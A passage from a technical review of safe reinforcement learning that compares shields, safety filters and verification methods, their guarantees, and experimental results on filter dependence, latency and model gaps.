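Chen and colleagues prove that, over T updates, every policy the agent runs meets all the constraints with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where δ is the permitted chance of error per update. The main assumptions are:

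- There is a known starting policy that meets every constraint with some margin.
- There are known limits on how sharply the action probabilities respond to changes in the weights.
- A known formula links the difference between two scores to the probability that a person prefers one output.
- The program can run the original and the altered policy with the same random numbers.
- Close to a limit, some change to the weights always improves all the nearly violated constraints at once.

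Reusing random numbers is easy with a language model but not with a drone in flight, because the wind it meets can't be reproduced. The constraints also apply to averages, so a policy that satisfies them can still produce a harmful output.

In a simulated problem with six states and three constraints, the new method never broke a constraint. A competing method broke constraints in about two thirds of its updates but earned more reward. These results do not confirm the theorem, because the experiment was too small to meet the theorem's conditions. With the standard formula for human preferences and the larger of the two sample sizes, the theorem's error allowance for each margin exceeds 1,200, whereas the starting margins were between 0.26 and 0.52.

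The researchers also trained a language model with three billion parameters, adjusting only eight of them. Its estimated safety margin stayed positive throughout, and its helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74. The competing method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies were over the limit. Other models had to simulate the human judges because 300 updates to the eight parameters required about 157 million judgments.

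## How the cases compare and where their guarantees fail

The nine main cases differ in what they check, and even more in what somebody has to know before training starts.

| Case | Checks | When | Needs beforehand | Guarantee | Covers the first training episode? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProVe | One policy snapshot | Whenever training pauses | Handwritten properties | The share of a region where the policy picks the forbidden action, at a chosen resolution | No |
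| Sampled penalty | The policy's choices at random inputs | After each collision | Properties, handwritten in the 2023 version | A margin of error for that share | No |
| CROP | The same, for properties built from crashes | After each collision | A collision signal and rules for merging properties | An estimate of that share, only for situations like past crashes | No |
| Shield from a known model | The next action | Before every action | A conservative model and rules in temporal logic | No run breaks the rules | Yes |
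| Robust shield | The next action and its risk budgets | Before every action | Unsafe states, possible transitions and simulator data | A limit on the risk per episode, with 95% confidence | Yes, if the simulator is accurate |
| Justified Speculative Control | The next action, and whether the last motion fitted the equations | At every step | Equations of motion with a proof, and the exact state | No collision while the equations hold | Yes |
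| VSRL | The next action, using positions detected in an image | Before every action | The same equations, a picture of each object and a limit on detector error | No collision while the equations and the error limit hold | Yes |
| REVEL | The next action, and each new symbolic policy | Before every action and at each shield update | A worst-case model and a safe hand-built policy | The agent stays in a set of safe states | Yes |
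| SafeAdapt | A box of network weights | Once, before the new task | A safe starting policy and a list of unsafe actions in the original task | The highest-scoring action stays safe in the original task | No, because the list omits the new task's hazards |

The five methods that cover the first episode all rely on a model of the environment and check each action before the agent takes it. The other four use no model and leave the first episode unprotected. Anisimov and colleagues consider it an advantage that SafeAdapt needs only a list of forbidden actions, since engineers can often write one without knowing the full dynamics. Such a list is easier to write for holes in ice than for a moving car.

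### Masking, replacement and projection

A method that finds an unsafe action must also determine what the agent does instead. It can mask unsafe actions in advance, replace them with safe ones, or project them, which means choosing the safe action closest to the agent's proposal. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared these options on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, and holding a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane while random forces pushed it. All three methods used the same set of safe states, and the researchers tested them with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds each.

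None of the protected agents broke a safety constraint. The unprotected ones did so in both tasks, even after their learning had converged.

The methods differed more in reward. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave the highest average reward and required the fewest interventions. On the pendulum, the choice of method made little difference. With the version of PPO that picks from a fixed list of actions, all variants but one averaged between −0.15 and −0.07, where 0 is perfect. The exception was projection when the agent learned from the corrected action, which averaged −0.52 and still needed the safety check to intervene in 28% of steps.

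Projection moves the agent only just inside the safe set, so fewer safe actions may remain at the next step, and a tiny numerical error can make the solver report that there are none. Masking is simple when the agent picks from a list of actions. For continuous actions, the version tested worked only with box-shaped safe sets centred on the full range of actions, and its results on the quadrotor were mixed.

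A small fixed penalty for each intervention improved learning more than the other changes tested. With it, agents using either replacement or projection earned more reward than the average unprotected agent. Learning from the corrected action helped agents using projection but harmed those using replacement, especially with PPO, which assumes that its data come from its own current policy. Könighofer and colleagues' advice to credit the reward to the action that the shield executes may therefore be wrong for PPO.

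### What an agent learns behind a filter

An agent that never experiences the results of its mistakes may not learn to avoid them. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this with 880 agents in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. "Run-time assurance" is their name for a shield or safety filter. The tasks were a pendulum task and docking one spacecraft with another in two or three dimensions, under a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft got closer. The researchers trained the agents with PPO and another common algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), using ten seeds per configuration. After training, they ran each agent with and without its filter.

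The table shows PPO's results with a filter that switches to a backup controller at the last moment. Returns in the docking tasks include deductions for speeding and for interventions.

| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with filter | Success without | Return with filter | Return without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% | 987.8 | 987.6 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% | 987.6 | 987.8 |
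| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% | 2.0 | −22.4 |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% | 1.8 | −18.0 |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% | −33.3 | −23.5 |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter, and that this is partly due to chance, because agents with the same setup but different random seeds differed in their dependence. Penalizing agents when the filter intervened made dependence less likely.

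Their test checks for a drop in success and return when the filter is off, which can miss dependence on the filter. With another type of filter, agents trained without the penalty docked successfully in 85% of episodes with the filter and 83% without it, so they were independent by this test. But the filter had intervened in about 242 of 349 steps, and without it the agents broke the speed rules in about 155 of 230 steps. Agents trained with the penalty averaged about one violation per episode without the filter and docked 89% of the time.

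The study also adds to the evidence against training PPO on corrected actions. On the pendulum, agents trained this way scored 851 out of 1,000 with the filter and 307 without it. In two-dimensional docking with the second type of filter, they never succeeded.

Hamilton and colleagues found more dependence with PPO than with SAC. However, the SAC agents had trouble learning to dock at all, so they had little success to lose.

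More recent results with SAC are much worse. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of simulated robots behind a filter based on control barrier functions. When they removed the filter, the SAC policy collided in 98% of episodes.

They give two reasons. First, suppose a robot near a wall proposes to drive at 0.5, 1 or 2 m/s, and the filter reduces all three to 0.1 m/s. The proposals have the same result, so the agent has no reason to prefer the slowest, and SAC may overvalue the fastest. Second, the filter keeps the robot out of near-collisions, so the training data contain almost no examples of how to escape from one.

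Their remedy addresses each problem separately. The policy learns only from the actions that the robots carried out, using an algorithm that does not require the policy to have chosen them. It also learns to imitate the filter in artificial near-collision states, which requires no risky driving. With only local sensor information and no filter, the resulting policies had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes, which puts the average collision rate below about 0.17% at 95% confidence. Policies trained with a competing method, reward shaping, collided in up to 44% of episodes. The remedy was less reliable when the policies received information about the whole scene, with collisions in up to 8.3% of episodes.

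Other researchers prefer to keep the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robots that use the same filter in training and deployment, so the policy learns strategies that rarely trigger it. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a filter together with the policy, supports this approach. When the researchers left the filter's effects out of the policy's training, the reward fell because PPO had not adapted to the interventions, and safety fell slightly.

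A filter also need not limit the agent's long-run performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a filter can perform as well in the long run as one trained to account for the safety constraints. This does not contradict the 98% collision rate, because the theorem applies to the policy and filter together.

In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents choose both a control signal and how long to hold it. Without the filter and its penalty, they had to update the signal more often, every 0.17 s instead of every 0.31 s when balancing a pole on a cart. They also controlled the cart and a quadrotor less accurately. The test removed the filter and the penalty together, so it does not show which mattered.

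Dependence on the filter does no harm if the filter always works, but it becomes dangerous if the filter fails or somebody switches it off to save computing time. Anisimov and colleagues add that a shield can hide that an agent has forgotten how to behave safely.

### Gaps in the model and the property

The guarantees of Justified Speculative Control, VSRL, REVEL and both shields can fail if the environment does something the model leaves out, because their proofs are about the model. ProVe, the sampled penalty and CROP avoid this problem only because they guarantee nothing about what happens after an action. SafeAdapt has no transition model, but its list of unsafe actions is wrong if it omits an action that can lead to harm.

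Fulton and Platzer's simulated car rarely crashed when its motion didn't match the equations, but Clement and colleagues' certified backup controller crashed in most of its runs.

Engineers can look for gaps in the model by comparing it with recordings of the real system, then widen it until it covers all the recorded behaviour. Krasowski and colleagues recommend such checks. The checks cannot reveal behaviour missing from the recordings, such as how a car brakes on ice if nobody has driven it there.

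In all nine cases, the property can fail to cover some unsafe outcomes. In the ACAS Xu tests, for example, satisfying every standard property did not rule out collisions. Some omissions are deliberate. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often aim for "legal safety", which leaves out collisions that other road users make unavoidable.

Safety properties also do not require the agent to accomplish anything. For example, a drone that hovers forever never hits a building. Könighofer and colleagues explain that a shield can keep the drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination, but guaranteeing that it arrives requires a further assumption, such as that the agent keeps exploring. Similarly, Fulton and Platzer's cruise-control policy was safe but usually lost the car ahead.

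### Wrong readings and late answers

Sensor errors can also affect every case. VSRL depends most directly on its object detector, since a single missed obstacle can invalidate the proof. In ProVe, the designer can allow for noise by enlarging the property's box, but only for as much noise as they expect.

A shield can handle uncertainty about the state by allowing only actions that are safe in every state the agent might be in. In the earlier drone example, the shield allows north and east in cell 2C, but only north in 3C. If the drone cannot tell which cell it is in, the shield lets it fly only north. Könighofer and colleagues warn that finding good policies under such uncertainty is hard and sometimes undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

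The two 2022 comparisons provide little evidence about this kind of failure, because Krasowski and colleagues assumed that the agent knows its state to within a fixed precision, and Hamilton and colleagues left sensor noise to future work.

A correct safety check is also useless if it finishes after the agent has to act. The shield from a known model mostly looks up precomputed answers, and Justified Speculative Control evaluates a short formula, so neither is likely to be late. The risk is greater for VSRL, which has to process an image first, and for the robust shield and REVEL, which do more calculation at each step.

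The joint filter used by Gadipudi and colleagues took 16.9 ms to make one decision for 20 robots, about a third of the roughly 50 ms between decisions. The filter has a constraint for each pair of robots, and the number of pairs rises from 190 with 20 robots to 780 with 40. Even if the time grew only in proportion to the pairs, 40 robots would need about 69 ms, which is longer than the time between decisions. The policy without a filter needed 0.6 ms per robot, regardless of team size.

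Some calculations become too slow well before this. Krasowski and colleagues report that standard Hamilton-Jacobi methods are infeasible beyond four state variables. Their benchmark method was also too slow for larger systems because it had to convert the safe set into another mathematical form.

If ProVe, the sampled penalty, CROP or SafeAdapt is slow, training takes longer or more snapshots go unchecked. The robot still acts on time because none of these methods runs between its decision and its movement.

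### When no action is safe

A proof that the agent can always choose a safe action fails if no safe action exists. The shield from a known model then has no winning region, and Könighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the safety requirement where possible. The robust shield can have the same problem when it has too little data. Justified Speculative Control, VSRL and REVEL give no guarantee if the agent starts outside their safe sets, and SafeAdapt assumes that every listed state has a safe action. The properties that CROP generates can be misleading in states where no action is safe.

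Gadipudi and colleagues found that robots controlled through acceleration can enter states where their filter's constraints have no solution. Momentum makes such states common, because a vehicle may be moving too fast to stop. In these states, the filter allows violations of the constraints but penalises large ones. This lets the program continue, but the original guarantee no longer applies.

Sometimes a safe action exists but the program cannot find it. Krasowski and colleagues had this problem with projection because of numerical errors. They recommend reusing an earlier solution or switching to a fail-safe controller.

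### Random exploration outside the proof

Shields, Justified Speculative Control, VSRL and REVEL check the action the agent is about to take, even if it chose that action at random. ProVe and SafeAdapt check only the highest-scoring action. The sampled penalty and CROP also count only the highest-scoring action when they estimate violations, so an agent with a low penalty may still act dangerously while exploring.

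SafeAdapt's proof does give a weak limit on random choices. In Frozen Lake, there are four possible actions. If at least one listed state has three safe ones, the proof requires safe actions to have a total probability above 75% in every listed state. An agent that draws its actions from these probabilities therefore makes an unsafe choice less than 25% of the time in each such state. Over five of these states, however, the chance of at least one unsafe choice could still be as high as

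1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%

This assumes the agent's choices are exactly as random as those in the proof. Raising the threshold to 99.9% would reduce the risk to about 0.5% but shrink the box of permitted weights.

A shield loses this advantage if the agent may sometimes bypass it to explore, as in the method by Brorholt and colleagues.

### The disagreement over models and estimates

Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for methods with hard guarantees during both training and operation. They argue that such guarantees are necessary wherever a failure would be disastrous, and that formal claims about safety require a way to verify states and actions. Their main evidence is that no protected run in their benchmark had a safety violation. In her thesis, Krasowski adds that agents that learn safety through rewards or soft constraints are typically unsafe in their first episodes, and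 that direct verification of a policy has to be redone after every update.

Marzari and colleagues emphasise in their 2026 survey that hard guarantees are difficult to scale. They observe that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small environments with a finite number of states. Combining an environment model with rules in temporal logic can make the model exponentially larger. Certificates such as barrier functions must themselves be verified. Marzari and colleagues therefore argue for probabilistic methods. The sampled penalty, one such method, can assess a policy with more than 20 inputs in a fraction of a second and needs no model of the room.

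Krasowski and colleagues argue that a complex system often needs only a simple safety model with an extra term for disturbances. The braking test supports them, since it uses only a few numbers to keep a car from hitting an obstacle. But if the disturbance term has to cover too much, the agent may be unable to do anything useful. Their review of 47 provably safe methods, which covers work up to about 2023, found few on high-dimensional systems and little real-world use. Könighofer and colleagues describe more recent applications in robotics and autonomous driving as first steps.

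The evidence for statistical estimates shows improvement only on average. Agents trained with the sampled penalty often had fewer collisions than the agents they were compared with, but they still collided, and they received the penalty only after a crash. These results would not justify training a robot arm beside a person. The estimates are more useful in a simulator, where the aim is a better final policy.

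Unfair comparisons make the dispute harder to settle. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce published results in safe reinforcement learning, they found that some studies gave the safe method easier starting conditions or tuned settings only for that method. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for such differences. Hamilton and colleagues do not name the studies.

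Gadipudi and colleagues combine the two approaches. A model-based filter protects the robots during training, and a statistical bound applies after its removal. For robots that control their speed directly, the probability of colliding with a particular obstacle at a given step is at most

C·E[ν²] / (αρ)²

Here ν is how much faster the robot approaches the obstacle than the filter would allow, ρ is the safety margin in metres, and α sets how quickly the robot may use up its distance from that margin. C limits how much more often the robot meets any kind of situation in use than in the artificial training states. With α = 2 per second, ρ = 0.1 m, C = 5 and a typical excess speed of 0.01 m/s, the bound is 1.25% per step. Over 100 steps this adds up to more than 100%, so the bound cannot certify a whole run. The measured collision rates were much lower, but they are test results, not guarantees.
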